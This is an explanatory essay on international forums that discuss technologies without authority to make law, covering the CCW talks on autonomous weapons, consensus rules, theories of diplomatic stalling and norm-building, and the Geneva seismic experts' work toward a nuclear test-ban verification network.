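# International technology forums without binding mandates: when they build norms and when they stall

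## Forums that can discuss but not make law

In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons, thirteen years after they took up the subject. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose members, currently 128 states, add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The working group that will write the text on them is an example of a common arrangement in international politics. Governments worried about a technology set up a forum where officials can exchange views, hear experts and write reports, but have no authority to make law and often none to draft it. Governments have held such talks on biological weapons, hostile uses of computer networks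 and advanced AI. Some observers think the talks produce the shared standards from which law later grows, while others think they give reluctant governments a respectable way to put law off.

### Mandates

A forum's mandate is its written authority to act, and it normally comes from a parent body. For a treaty such as the CCW, the parent body is the treaty's members, who meet annually and also hold larger review conferences to assess the treaty and set the work for the following years. The UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces the practice of holding these conferences about every five years to a suggestion made at the first one. The fifth conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, a working group that has met ever since. The UN General Assembly can also create a forum by resolution, as it did for cyber security. A government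 can convene a summit without a parent body by inviting the participants itself.

A mandate fixes the task, the time allowed for it and the body that will receive the result. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked under its first three-year mandate. Its Dutch chair explained in a statement that the group had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026 and, if possible, finish a year early (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). States also negotiate the number of meeting days. Seven states that wanted a quick treaty asked for 25 days of talks in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days in each of two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The members settled on ten days a year, which is not much time for 128 states to draft a text line by line.

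What matters most is whether the mandate is one for discussion or for negotiation. Under a discussion mandate a group may exchange views and report, but may not negotiate a legal text. A negotiating mandate is the authority to draft and agree such a text, usually a treaty or a protocol. Even then the group does not make law by itself. The parties have to adopt the text, and it obliges only the states that go on to join it. Two invented clauses on an imaginary subject show how far one verb can change the work:

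> The Group shall consider an instrument on armed satellites and report to the parties in 2028.

> The Group shall negotiate an instrument on armed satellites and report to the parties in 2028.

Under the first clause, delegates can debate whether an instrument is desirable, what it might contain and what form it might take. If one delegation tables draft articles, another can object that drafting is outside the mandate, and the chair will find it hard to disagree. The group has done its job once it submits a report, even one that records differing views. If the clause said "negotiate" instead of "consider", the meeting's task would be to agree on draft articles. Delegations would bargain over wording and ask their capitals for instructions on each clause, and they would have failed if they came back without a text. "Elaborate" would fall somewhere between the two, because delegates could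 write text, but a government could later maintain that it never agreed to bargain over obligations.

Diplomats therefore fight over these words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on the last night of the November conference, the draft still read "negotiate" at about two in the morning but "elaborate" by half past three, after Russia objected. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome, and his details from the closed room are second-hand. The change itself is not in doubt, because the adopted decision does not contain the word "negotiate", as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

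The object of the verb can matter as much as the verb itself. In 2013 the CCW's members asked only for a meeting "to discuss the questions", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 they told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the UN (2022) recorded. The 2023 wording, which the UN (2025) reprinted, was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The 2026 decision uses "elaborate" again but applies it to an instrument, so the group may now write the instrument itself and not just ideas for it. This is the strongest mandate the group has had, but it still doesn't authorize the group to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the experts are to recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a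 binding protocol or as a non-binding framework.

### The consensus rule

The CCW's members decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. This is less strict than requiring unanimous support, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. But a single objection can block any decision, including procedural ones. 日本時事新聞 reported that at the November conference the parties could not adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure.

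The consensus rule pulls texts towards whatever the most reluctant state will accept, which ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls "a low common denominator". It also keeps every partial agreement provisional. The working draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation can therefore accept a paragraph in March and withdraw its support in September because it dislikes a different one. This protects governments from making concessions and getting nothing in return, but it also means that years of provisional agreement can end without an adopted text.

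In the General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can adopt a resolution. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and three weeks later in Geneva they could still block the move to negotiations.

There is a serious case for keeping the consensus rule. The states most able to build a weapon are the ones whose restraint matters most, and they are unlikely to join a body that can outvote them. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules need consensus among all the states concerned, including those with the advanced technology. Governments that want stricter rules can leave a blocked forum and negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, a move known as forum exit, but that treaty would not cover the objectors' weapons.

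### Who attends and what comes out

The name "group of governmental experts" covers two different kinds of body. In the CCW, all parties may attend, as may states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. The UN's cyber groups of the same name had limited membership. For cyber security, the UN later used the open-ended working group (OEWG), which is open to any member state.

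Non-governmental groups can usually listen and sometimes speak, but they have no part in the decision. The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on cyber security that began work in 2026, has unusually explicit rules on this. Only member states negotiate and make decisions, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and other participants have a "strictly consultative" role. Companies, universities and most campaign groups are admitted only if no state objects. An objecting state must tell the chair but need not give its reasons. The chair then has up to three months to persuade the state to withdraw its objection, and can ask the members to decide the case only if there is consensus to do so. An organisation that is admitted keeps its place for a five-year cycle. At a summit on AI, by contrast, the host government decides whom to invite, and company executives may sit in the same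 hall as ministers.

These meetings most often produce a report, which carries some weight if the members agree on it. The GGE adopted its report on the work of 2024 to 2026 by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates (UN, 2026). If members cannot agree, the chair may issue a summary of the discussion instead, as happened when the GGE's 2020 session closed late, in April 2021. Such a summary commits no government to anything, but it can preserve wording for the next attempt.

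Forums also produce principles, such as the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019, and declarations, which are the usual product of summits. Written international commitments that lack legal force are called soft law. A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states, whether or not it is law. A declaration becomes soft law on the day governments endorse it, but whether it becomes a norm depends on what they expect of one another afterwards, which takes longer to find out.

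Finally, forums produce further mandates. The GGE's 2022 report recommended that the group continue its work. The UN's cyber working group went further in July 2025, when its members adopted by consensus a final report that established the Global Mechanism, as Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) describes. The General Assembly endorsed it, so a temporary forum for discussion led to a permanent one. An optimist could call this institution-building, but it is also what one would expect if participants found it easier to agree on more talks than on anything else.

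### Stalling, deadlock and slow progress

Stalling means taking part in talks in order to prevent or postpone an agreement. This purpose distinguishes it from deadlock and slow progress. In a deadlock, the states want an agreement but cannot find one, because the least that one side needs is more than the other can give. In slow progress, they are getting closer to agreement, but at a pace that exasperates outsiders. After ten years, any of the three can leave the same record of several reports, a renewed mandate and no treaty.

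It is hard for outsiders to judge a government's purpose, partly because a government could have an honest reason for almost any move that causes delay. Before the November conference, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument and a five-year mandate, with a first version due by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. A government that sincerely preferred flexible guidance would make the same case as one that wanted five more years without rules.

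Russia's head of delegation reportedly said in November that he had no authority from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That may well have been true, but a capital can also withhold instructions on purpose, and Løvold writes that delegates in the corridors suspected Moscow of doing so.

The consensus rule makes governments' positions even harder for an observer to judge. Since one objection is enough to block a proposal, other governments that dislike it can stay silent, and more states may be stalling than objecting. A government can also support a treaty loudly because it counts on someone else to block it, so the 163 votes in New York may not all be firm commitments. The final document of the November conference records what the parties failed to adopt, but not which states objected or why, and the decisive bargaining took place in private.

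A government's aims can also conflict or change. A foreign ministry may want a treaty that the defence ministry wants to prevent, and an election can turn a stalling government into a willing one, or the reverse.

People who followed the talks closely disagreed about the November result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", ABC News reported.

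### Four processes and three views

A single episode is weak evidence, so it helps to compare processes that differ in their rules and in how long they have run. The biological weapons talks are useful to include because they had a negotiating mandate for some years.

| Process | Start | Decision rule | Type of mandate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons verification talks | 1992 | Consensus | Discussion 1992–93; negotiating 1995–2001; discussion since 2003 | No verification protocol |
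| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | 2014 | Consensus | Discussion to 2026; drafting, legal force undecided, 2027–28 | Next session March 2027; report due 2028 |
| UN cyber talks | 2004 | Consensus | Discussion | Permanent Global Mechanism |
| AI summits | 2023 | None; each government chooses whether to endorse | None; host sets agenda | Voluntary declarations; no treaty |

There are three competing views of such forums. The first is that reluctant governments use them to stall. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls the extreme case, a forum whose rules exclude making or carrying out policy, an "empty institution". A more hopeful view is that discussion builds norms even without a mandate to negotiate, because officials who meet for years develop common terms and expectations that a later treaty can use. Others don't think the talks should lead to a treaty. They argue that binding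 rules would do harm or would come too early, while the technology is still changing, and that a forum that only discusses is doing what it should.

Much of the dispute about these forums is over whether an outsider can tell stalling from honest disagreement. Where stalling does occur, it matters whether the forum's rules cause the delay or whether the same governments would block agreement in any forum. The optimistic view depends on long discussion narrowing disagreement, and on non-binding norms changing what states do as well as what they sign. There is also disagreement about how much harm waiting does. Ten years of talks may do little harm if the weapon is still only a design when they end, but a great deal if armies already have it in service.

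## The view that such forums are used to stall

Governments can gain from talks even when the talks fail. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, called these gains "side effects" in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). A government can use a negotiation to keep in touch with an opponent, gather intelligence, mislead the other side, make propaganda or impress a third party. Iklé's definition of negotiation allows for this by saying that governments put forward proposals "ostensibly" to reach agreement. Side effects aren't always discreditable. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* points out that a government may talk to show its own public that it has "gone the extra mile" before doing something else.

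People who think technology forums serve mainly to stall take Iklé's point further. They argue that a government with a lead in some weapon wants neither a treaty that would take away its lead nor a reputation for refusing to discuss the danger. A forum with a discussion mandate lets it avoid both, because it can send a delegation, praise the process and tell parliament and the press that the matter is in hand. Governments that are willing to negotiate have a limited number of arms control diplomats, so they wait for the next session instead of starting negotiations elsewhere, while the weapon goes from prototype to stockpile. On this view, the forum is worse than no forum, because without it the pressure for rules would have gone into more useful efforts.

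### Negotiators who do not want a deal

Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied this behaviour in an experiment. They define a false negotiator as a party that takes part with no intention of reaching an agreement, typically because it expects events to improve its position if it waits. Walking out would defeat this purpose, so a false negotiator has to keep the talks going without letting them succeed.

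The researchers paired 38 students for a week of bargaining by instant message. One student in each pair represented a government agency, and the other represented a technology company that wanted a large grant and the freedom to hire workers from outside the region. In ten pairs, the company's negotiator scored best by reaching an agreement. In the other nine, the researchers told the company's negotiator that the government official would soon retire and that the successor would be more generous. Without telling any of the students to stall, they set the scores in these pairs so that the company did better without an agreement but did worst of all if the government broke off the talks.

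Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. The false negotiators took about 60 per cent longer to answer messages. On average, they made a concrete offer after 27 minutes of talks, compared with 17 for the sincere negotiators. They mentioned outside constraints, such as demanding shareholders, about seven times as often, and they had made these constraints up. Four of the nine said they were representatives with no authority to sign, which no sincere negotiator did. They also spoke more than twice as often about cooperation and mutual benefit.

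Students who faced a false negotiator did not notice the insincerity. When the researchers asked afterwards how far the other side had wanted "no agreement at all", these students gave an average rating of 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.0 from students who had faced a sincere negotiator. But they did find the false negotiators more frustrating and less professional.

Nineteen pairs of students are a small sample, and a meeting of 128 states differs from a conversation between two people. Glozman and colleagues suggest treating the tactics as a syndrome, since any one of them may be innocent but several together should worry the other side. Their own example shows how hard this is to apply. In 2013 they saw warning signs in Iran's nuclear talks, including stalling for time and seemingly invented constraints. Two years later Iran reached a nuclear agreement with six powers. Iran may have been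 stalling and then changed its mind, and the researchers allow for such changes in general. But anyone who took the 2013 signs as proof that Iran would never agree would have been wrong.

Min (2025), in *Words of War*, looked for insincere talks in two centuries of wars between states. He calls talks insincere when at least one side takes part for reasons unrelated or contrary to reaching agreement, such as gaining an advantage for the next round of fighting. His theory centres on the "reversion outcome", which is what a side can expect if the talks fail. A sincere negotiator wants to escape that outcome, while an insincere one uses the talks to improve it.

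In Min's data, the two sides held no negotiations on about 83 per cent of war days, partly because an offer to talk can look like weakness. His main finding is that talks tend to be insincere when outsiders can push the two sides to negotiate but it is not yet clear from the fighting who is likely to win, and such talks can make a war worse.

Min's findings on wartime negotiation do not apply directly to technology forums, although outside pressure is also strong there and nobody knows how good the weapons will be. Armies learn from battles roughly what settlement they could get, but governments arguing about a weapon that few have used cannot learn that way. The gains from stalling are also harder to trace. If a general gains a few weeks, historians can find out what the army did with them, but it is much harder to find out what a government gained from ten years of meetings in Geneva. Min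 also counts only exchanges of explicit proposals as negotiation, so some sessions under a discussion mandate would not qualify.

### Empty institutions

Insincere bargaining explains why a government might join talks it wants to fail, but not why governments often found a permanent body on the same subject after such talks fail. Radoslav Dimitrov of Western University in Canada developed his theory of empty institutions to explain these bodies, drawing on 21 rounds of environmental negotiations and 44 interviews.

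Dimitrov distinguishes an empty institution from a weak one, which has powers but achieves little with them. The governments that design an empty institution deliberately give it no power to make policy or carry it out.

In Dimitrov's theory, such a body has two functions. It hides failure, because ministers who have spent years on a treaty and have to come home without one can announce a new forum, which looks like a result. It also acts as a decoy, because governments can point to it whenever somebody asks for real rules. On the Ecopolitics Podcast, Dimitrov paraphrased their answer as "We don't need anything else", and he argued that an empty institution in this way neutralises political pressure and legitimises collective inaction. The decoy function is the more serious charge because it prevents later attempts, while hiding a failure may do no further harm.

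Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, offers one explanation for why governments that wanted a treaty would go along with such a forum. He argues that by the 1990s governments had accepted a norm of "environmental multilateralism", the expectation that states deal with environmental problems together. No government wants to be the one that gives up on cooperation, so all of them stay in talks that have plainly failed, and a norm that most people would call good can therefore produce hollow institutions.

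His leading example is the UN Forum on Forests. In 1990 the G7 group of rich industrial countries called for a global forest convention. Developing countries, notably Malaysia and India, saw it as an attempt to control what they did with their own forests. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced only a statement of non-binding principles. Governments continued the discussion in a temporary panel from 1995 to 1997, then in another temporary body until 2000.

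During the talks, Malaysia came to support a treaty and the United States began to oppose one. By 2000 Canada and Costa Rica led the governments in favour, and the United States and Brazil led the opposition. The opponents preferred a permanent forum for policy dialogue, and the UN's Economic and Social Council created one that October, after ten years of talks. On a treaty, the founding resolution required only that the forum consider, within five years, the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework on forests.

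No such mandate followed. The forum agreed on a non-binding instrument on forests in 2007, and a strategic plan with voluntary goals came in 2017. As of 2026, the forum still exists under an arrangement that runs to 2030, and there is no global forest treaty.

The forum fits the first half of Dimitrov's theory better than the second. Treaty talks had failed before the forum existed, so it cannot have caused that failure, though it could help to hide it. To show that it acted as a decoy, one would have to show that governments would have negotiated a treaty after 2000 without the forum. That is doubtful because the United States and Brazil were both opposed. Canada and the other willing states could also have written their own treaty but did not.

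Weapons forums only partly fit the definition of an empty institution. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can adopt binding protocols and have adopted several, so the CCW itself does not fit. Its working group on autonomous weapons came closer to fitting while it had only a mandate to hold discussions.

### Holding out for better terms

Talks can drag on for years without anyone acting in bad faith. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation into two stages. Governments first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. Political scientists had concentrated on enforcement and concluded that a long future helps, because a state that cheats today loses the other side's cooperation for years. Fearon showed that a long future also makes the bargaining harder. If an agreement will last for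 decades, so will the benefit of slightly better terms, which makes them worth waiting for.

In his model two states must choose between two deals, worth *x* and *y* to the first state and 1 − *x* and 1 − *y* to the second. Since *x* is larger than *y*, the first state wants deal *x* and the second wants deal *y*, but both would take either deal over none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. While they wait, they pay costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a state values a benefit for each year that it has to wait, so a low *r* means that the state cares a lot about the future. If the states don't settle immediately, the expected delay in years is:

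*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

As *r* approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. In Fearon's numerical example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each state's cost of waiting is 5 and *r* is 10 per cent. The expected delay is one year, and the states agree within that year about 63 per cent of the time. If *r* falls to 2 per cent, the expected delay rises to five years. If *r* stays at 10 per cent but each state's cost of waiting falls to 0.5, the expected delay is ten years.

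How much a state loses by waiting matters a great deal for a new weapon, because a state that is ahead in developing it may lose very little by going without a treaty. Fearon also worked out a version of his model in which neither state knows how much the other loses by waiting. In that version, the state that loses less holds out longer, and the other learns from the delay that its rival can keep waiting.

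These figures come from the equilibrium with the most delay, and Fearon notes that agreement comes sooner in others. His model allows only two possible deals, and he concedes that real governments can usually agree on something in between. He also concedes that it is unclear from bargaining theory whether a long future would still cause delay if they could do so. Technical complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics also slow talks down.

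Every state in this model wants a deal, so the model is as much an alternative to the stalling view as support for it. Only a government that never wanted a treaty is stalling, but one that holds out for ten years to get a better treaty looks much the same.

Fearon comes closer to the stalling view when he considers agreements that nobody could enforce, for instance because cheating would be too hard to detect. Governments then have no reason to bargain seriously. They might discuss how to make monitoring possible, decline to bargain at all, or engage in what he calls "nonserious bargaining", making vague commitments for other political purposes.

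His example is US policy in the 1950s. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other from the air. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, supported it as a way to divert public pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. Dulles wrote that June that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. In the 1960s satellites made it possible to count missiles. The two governments then bargained seriously, though still slowly, and reached the first SALT agreements in 1972. Better monitoring had made an agreement worth bargaining over, although the two sides still disagreed about its terms.

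### Why a reluctant state attends

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A government leads in building armed satellites, and other states want a treaty against them. It compares the cost of three options, in points:

- **Sign.** The government gives up a military advantage worth 50 but gains 20 from its rivals' restraint, for a net cost of 30.
- **Refuse openly.** This costs 15 in damaged relations. There is also a one-in-four chance that the other states write a treaty without it, which would cost it 40 in stigma and lost partners. That adds 10, for a total of 25.
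- **Attend without agreeing.** This costs 5 in staff time and small concessions. There is a one-in-ten chance that the government ends up having to sign after all, at a cost of 30. That adds 3, for a total of 8.

The government attends. Its choice changes if the circumstances do:

| Circumstances | Sign | Refuse openly | Attend without agreeing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 25 | 8 | Attend |
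| Good monitoring makes rivals' restraint worth 60 | −10 | 25 | 4 | Sign |
| Others will certainly write their own treaty if talks fail | 30 | 55 | 44 | Sign |
| Outside pressure disappears | 30 | 0 | 5 | Refuse |

In this example, a reluctant state attends when it faces moderate pressure. It would stay away if it faced none, and it would sign if the other states credibly threatened to leave the forum and make their own treaty. That treaty would not legally bind the state, but the threat works because its government expects the treaty to hurt it in other ways. The consensus rule also matters because it keeps the state's risk of having to sign at one in ten.

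The table does not show whether the government is cynical. A government that sincerely believed the treaty would make the world more dangerous might write down the same numbers, and it would also attend the forum.

### The tactics

The best-documented case of a state attending without wanting an agreement is probably Saudi Arabia in the UN climate talks. Joanna Depledge, who had worked for the UN's climate secretariat, examined it in *Striving for No* (2008), a study of delegations that take part to obstruct a deal. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), from CSSN, a network of social scientists who study climate politics, updated her account. Saudi envoys were among the most active in all parts of the talks, and there was little sign of change in the strategy the country had followed since the 1990s.

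The most powerful way to stall is to object under a consensus rule. Oil exporters secured this option when the climate conferences began in 1995, by keeping the parties from adopting a voting rule. The parties still haven't adopted one, so they have to decide by consensus.

Many of the other tactics use up time. A delegation can dispute the agenda until little of the session is left for the items on it. It can also tie one item to another. Saudi Arabia has pressed to link progress on helping countries adapt to climate change to progress on compensating oil exporters for lost income, although few other governments wanted to pay that compensation. Arguments over definitions can last for years if a delegation refuses to discuss rules until everyone agrees on what the rules would cover. This works especially well with new technologies, because the terms are often unclear.

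Delegations can also try to keep out observers, who might tell the public which governments are blocking progress. The admission rules of the UN's new cyber forum make this easy.

Asking for more study and questioning existing studies are both harder to criticise. CSSN describes undermining science as a core strategy of the Saudi envoys, both in the negotiations and in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. At the 2018 climate conference, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait objected to "welcoming" an IPCC report, as other governments wanted, and preferred to "note" it.

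When a forum's mandate runs out, a stalling government can support renewing it on the same terms. This takes almost no effort, looks constructive and puts the decision off for another few years.

Each of these moves can also be made in good faith. The case that Saudi Arabia uses them to stall is persuasive because its delegation has used so many of them for so long, and because a country that depends on oil sales has an obvious motive.

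The climate talks still produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, even though Saudi Arabia took part and there was no voting rule. Obstruction did not prevent either agreement, though critics of both would say it made them weaker than they might have been.

Some observers put more of the blame on the talks themselves. Danielle Falzon, a sociologist at Rutgers University who has interviewed dozens of participants, told Inside Climate News' *Built to Fail* that the UN runs the annual meetings like a corporate conference. The article argues that the rules and habits of the talks favour the status quo. If so, they would cause delay even if no one were determined to obstruct progress. Supporters of the stalling view can reply that states which benefit from those rules have a strong reason to keep them. *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* (Petri and Karlas, 2025) does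 identify possible reforms that the parties have not used.

### Proving intent

The stalling view is a claim about governments' motives, which Dimitrov concedes are hard to prove. Governments rarely publish instructions to obstruct. Diplomats have reasons to keep quiet about any such instructions they know of and to exaggerate their suspicions about rival delegations. The forty-four interviews help, but they are mostly evidence of what the participants believed about one another.

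The view that governments use these forums to stall can be made to fit almost any result. If a forum produces nothing, proponents can say its founders intended that. They can call a voluntary declaration a cover for failure and a stronger mandate a concession to buy more time. Studying only forums that never gained real powers cannot show how often governments later gave such powers to similar forums. To make the view testable, its proponents have to say in advance what a sincere government would do differently.

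Archives sometimes reveal, decades later, whether states used a forum to stall. In the 1970s, Sweden, Mexico and other states outside the two Cold War alliances pressed for bans on napalm, landmines and other conventional weapons. Britain and the United States took part in the talks. British records show that officials wanted the expert meetings held in Lucerne or Lugano instead of Geneva, because Sweden's negotiator would find it harder to gather support there. In early 1977 David Hughes-Morgan, who negotiated for Britain's Ministry of Defence, wrote that the ideal task was to be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to assist while ensuring that the work made "no real progress".

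Despite this plain statement of an intention to stall, the talks ended in 1980 with the CCW, which places legal limits on the use of mines and incendiary weapons. The reluctant governments had concluded that they would lose all credibility if they only criticised the Swedish proposals, so they drafted milder ones of their own. Those drafts became the basis of the treaty. Mexico also pressed successfully for a way to review it, which is why the CCW has review conferences.

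## The view that discussion without a mandate builds norms

People who think that discussion builds norms would expect Britain's attempt to obstruct the CCW to end as it did. They argue that a government may join talks for bad reasons, but once there it has to justify its position, answer objections and endorse reports, which makes a treaty harder to refuse later. In their view, the forum doesn't need a negotiating mandate for this and may work better without one, because delegates who are not drafting law can admit that an opponent has a point without committing their governments to anything.

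Political scientists have described several ways that discussion without a mandate could build norms. Only some of these require governments to be sincere, so an observer should look for different signs of each.

### Persuasion

The most ambitious claim is that argument changes governments' minds. Thomas Risse developed it from the philosophy of Jürgen Habermas. In *Let's Argue!* (2000), he describes arguing as a third kind of behaviour in world politics, alongside pursuing fixed interests and following accepted norms. Governments that bargain use threats and promises to get what they already want, while governments that argue try to establish what is true or right, and each will change its position if the other has the better case. In *Global Governance and Communicative Action* (2004), Risse adds that governments can learn new facts through arguing, reconsider their interests and judge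 together whether a norm is valid.

One of Risse's examples is German reunification. In Washington on 31 May 1990, President George H. W. Bush told Mikhail Gorbachev that under the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding 1975 agreement, every state could choose its own alliances, so a united Germany could choose NATO. Gorbachev agreed, to the visible dismay of his advisers. But the Soviet Union was also short of money, and West Germany was arranging loans, so ordinary bargaining could also explain the concession.

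If discussion persuades a government, that government should sometimes concede points that hurt its own case and get nothing in return. Its officials should give the same reasons in private as in public. Its position should change after new evidence, and not just after an election or a payment. These signs are hard to isolate because negotiators also give reasons when they bargain. In *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) set out to study arguing and bargaining in real talks, after years of mainly theoretical debate among German-speaking scholars.

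A dispute about Soviet nuclear tests is a clearer case. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but many Americans suspected for years that some Soviet tests in Kazakhstan were well above the limit. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, explain that these suspicions rested on measurements of one type of seismic wave. The old, stable rock under the Kazakh site transmits such waves better than the rock under the Nevada site, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. Measurements of another type of wave gave lower estimates. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the controversy died down. The three seismologists worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that had produced some of the lower estimates, so they have a stake in this account. But both governments could check the answer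 for themselves, which is unusual in diplomacy.

### Holding governments to their own words

In Frank Schimmelfennig's theory of rhetorical entrapment, governments can be held to a principle without changing their minds. They often appeal to a principle because it suits them at the time. If the same principle later requires something they don't want, other governments can quote their words back at them, leaving them to go along or look like hypocrites.

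Schimmelfennig set out the theory in 2001 to explain why the European Union admitted the formerly communist countries. Western European governments had said for decades that their community was open to all of Europe's democracies. After 1989 several of them, including France, expected enlargement to cost them money or reduce their influence, and preferred looser association agreements. Governments that favoured enlargement kept reminding them of these promises. The reluctant members gave way in stages, beginning with a commitment in principle in 1993, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

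An entrapped government still dislikes the policy, and its private papers should show this. In public, it stops rejecting the aim and instead disputes the timing and details. It should also concede more in open sessions, where others can shame it, than in closed ones. The British records from the 1970s fit this description well.

Because of entrapment, the exact wording of a report matters even when the report has no legal force. A government can interpret a vague sentence however it likes, so only a clear one will trap it. Entrapment also depends on governments caring what the others think of them. EU members, who had to work together every week and claimed to share a set of values, had much more to lose from being called hypocrites than a military power does when it faces its rivals in Geneva.

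### The life cycle of a norm

In 1998 Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a successful norm. In the first, emergence, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters the second stage, a cascade, in which others adopt it because they want to be seen as respectable. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and no longer argue about it.

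Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Those states must also include some whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. A third of the CCW's 128 members is about 43, but 43 states with no plans to build autonomous weapons would not be enough to tip a norm against those weapons.

Before the tipping point in the spread of women's right to vote, governments usually granted it only where a strong domestic movement demanded it. Afterwards, many did so without such pressure. This suggests that if a cascade has begun for a technology norm, governments that face no campaign at home should be adopting the norm, and faster than before. Governments that violate it should start to deny or excuse what they did instead of defending it.

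A discussion forum could help in the first stage, because it gives campaigners access to officials and lets everyone see which governments have changed their positions. But many norms never reach a tipping point, and scholars have mostly studied those that did.

### Soft law as a cheap first step

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often have practical reasons to begin with soft law. International commitments differ in how strongly they oblige a state, how precise they are and how much power they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Governments can therefore agree on it sooner, give up less of their freedom and revise it more easily if the technology develops unexpectedly. After some years, they know better how burdensome compliance is and may accept stricter terms. Abbott and Snidal don't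 claim that this always happens, and they think governments are sometimes better off with soft law permanently.

For example, in 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how countries should help each other after a nuclear accident and tell each other about radioactive releases. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two binding conventions on the same subjects, drawing on the guidelines.

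If soft law is a first step toward binding law, later texts should be more precise and add reporting or checks. Some governments should write the commitments into their national laws, and treaty drafters should reuse the wording. If governments are still endorsing the same general sentences ten years later, the text is probably a substitute for binding law. One might ask whether this is true of the UN's 11 voluntary norms on conduct in cyberspace.

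### The seismologists in Geneva

The best historical evidence for this view comes from the ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to verify such a ban. Underground tests were difficult to verify because their seismic signals can resemble those of small earthquakes. The experts designed a network of about 180 control posts but expected it to leave some events unexplained. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that the Soviets estimated 20 events a year would need an inspection, while the Americans estimated 100. Governments never built the network, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground.

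After one of the experts' occasional meetings, in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They thought a group of experts needed to work continuously, with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed such a group, and on 22 July 1976 the standing disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Unlike the conference, the GSE could not negotiate treaties. Its task was to specify a system for detecting and identifying seismic events around the world.

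The GSE first met that August. Soviet experts missed the first session but came to later ones. In its first report, in March 1978, the group proposed a network of more than fifty existing or planned stations. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal it detected, including details such as arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording, called a waveform, only on request, because a waveform contained far more data than the telex lines of the time could easily carry. International data centres would combine the summaries to locate each event.

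The group then tried out its ideas, first in small trials and later in three global tests. The figures in this table come from Ringdal and colleagues:

| Test | Dates | Stations | Countries | Data centres | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | October to December 1984 | 75 | 37 | 3 | Summaries |
| GSETT-2 | April to June 1991 | 60 | 34 | 4 | Summaries and waveforms |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 by the end | 60 by the end | 1 | Continuous waveforms from the main stations |

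After the 1984 test, the group concluded that stations needed better equipment and common standards. In 1991 four centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the same data and merged their lists of events. That experience confirmed that a permanent system should have only one centre.

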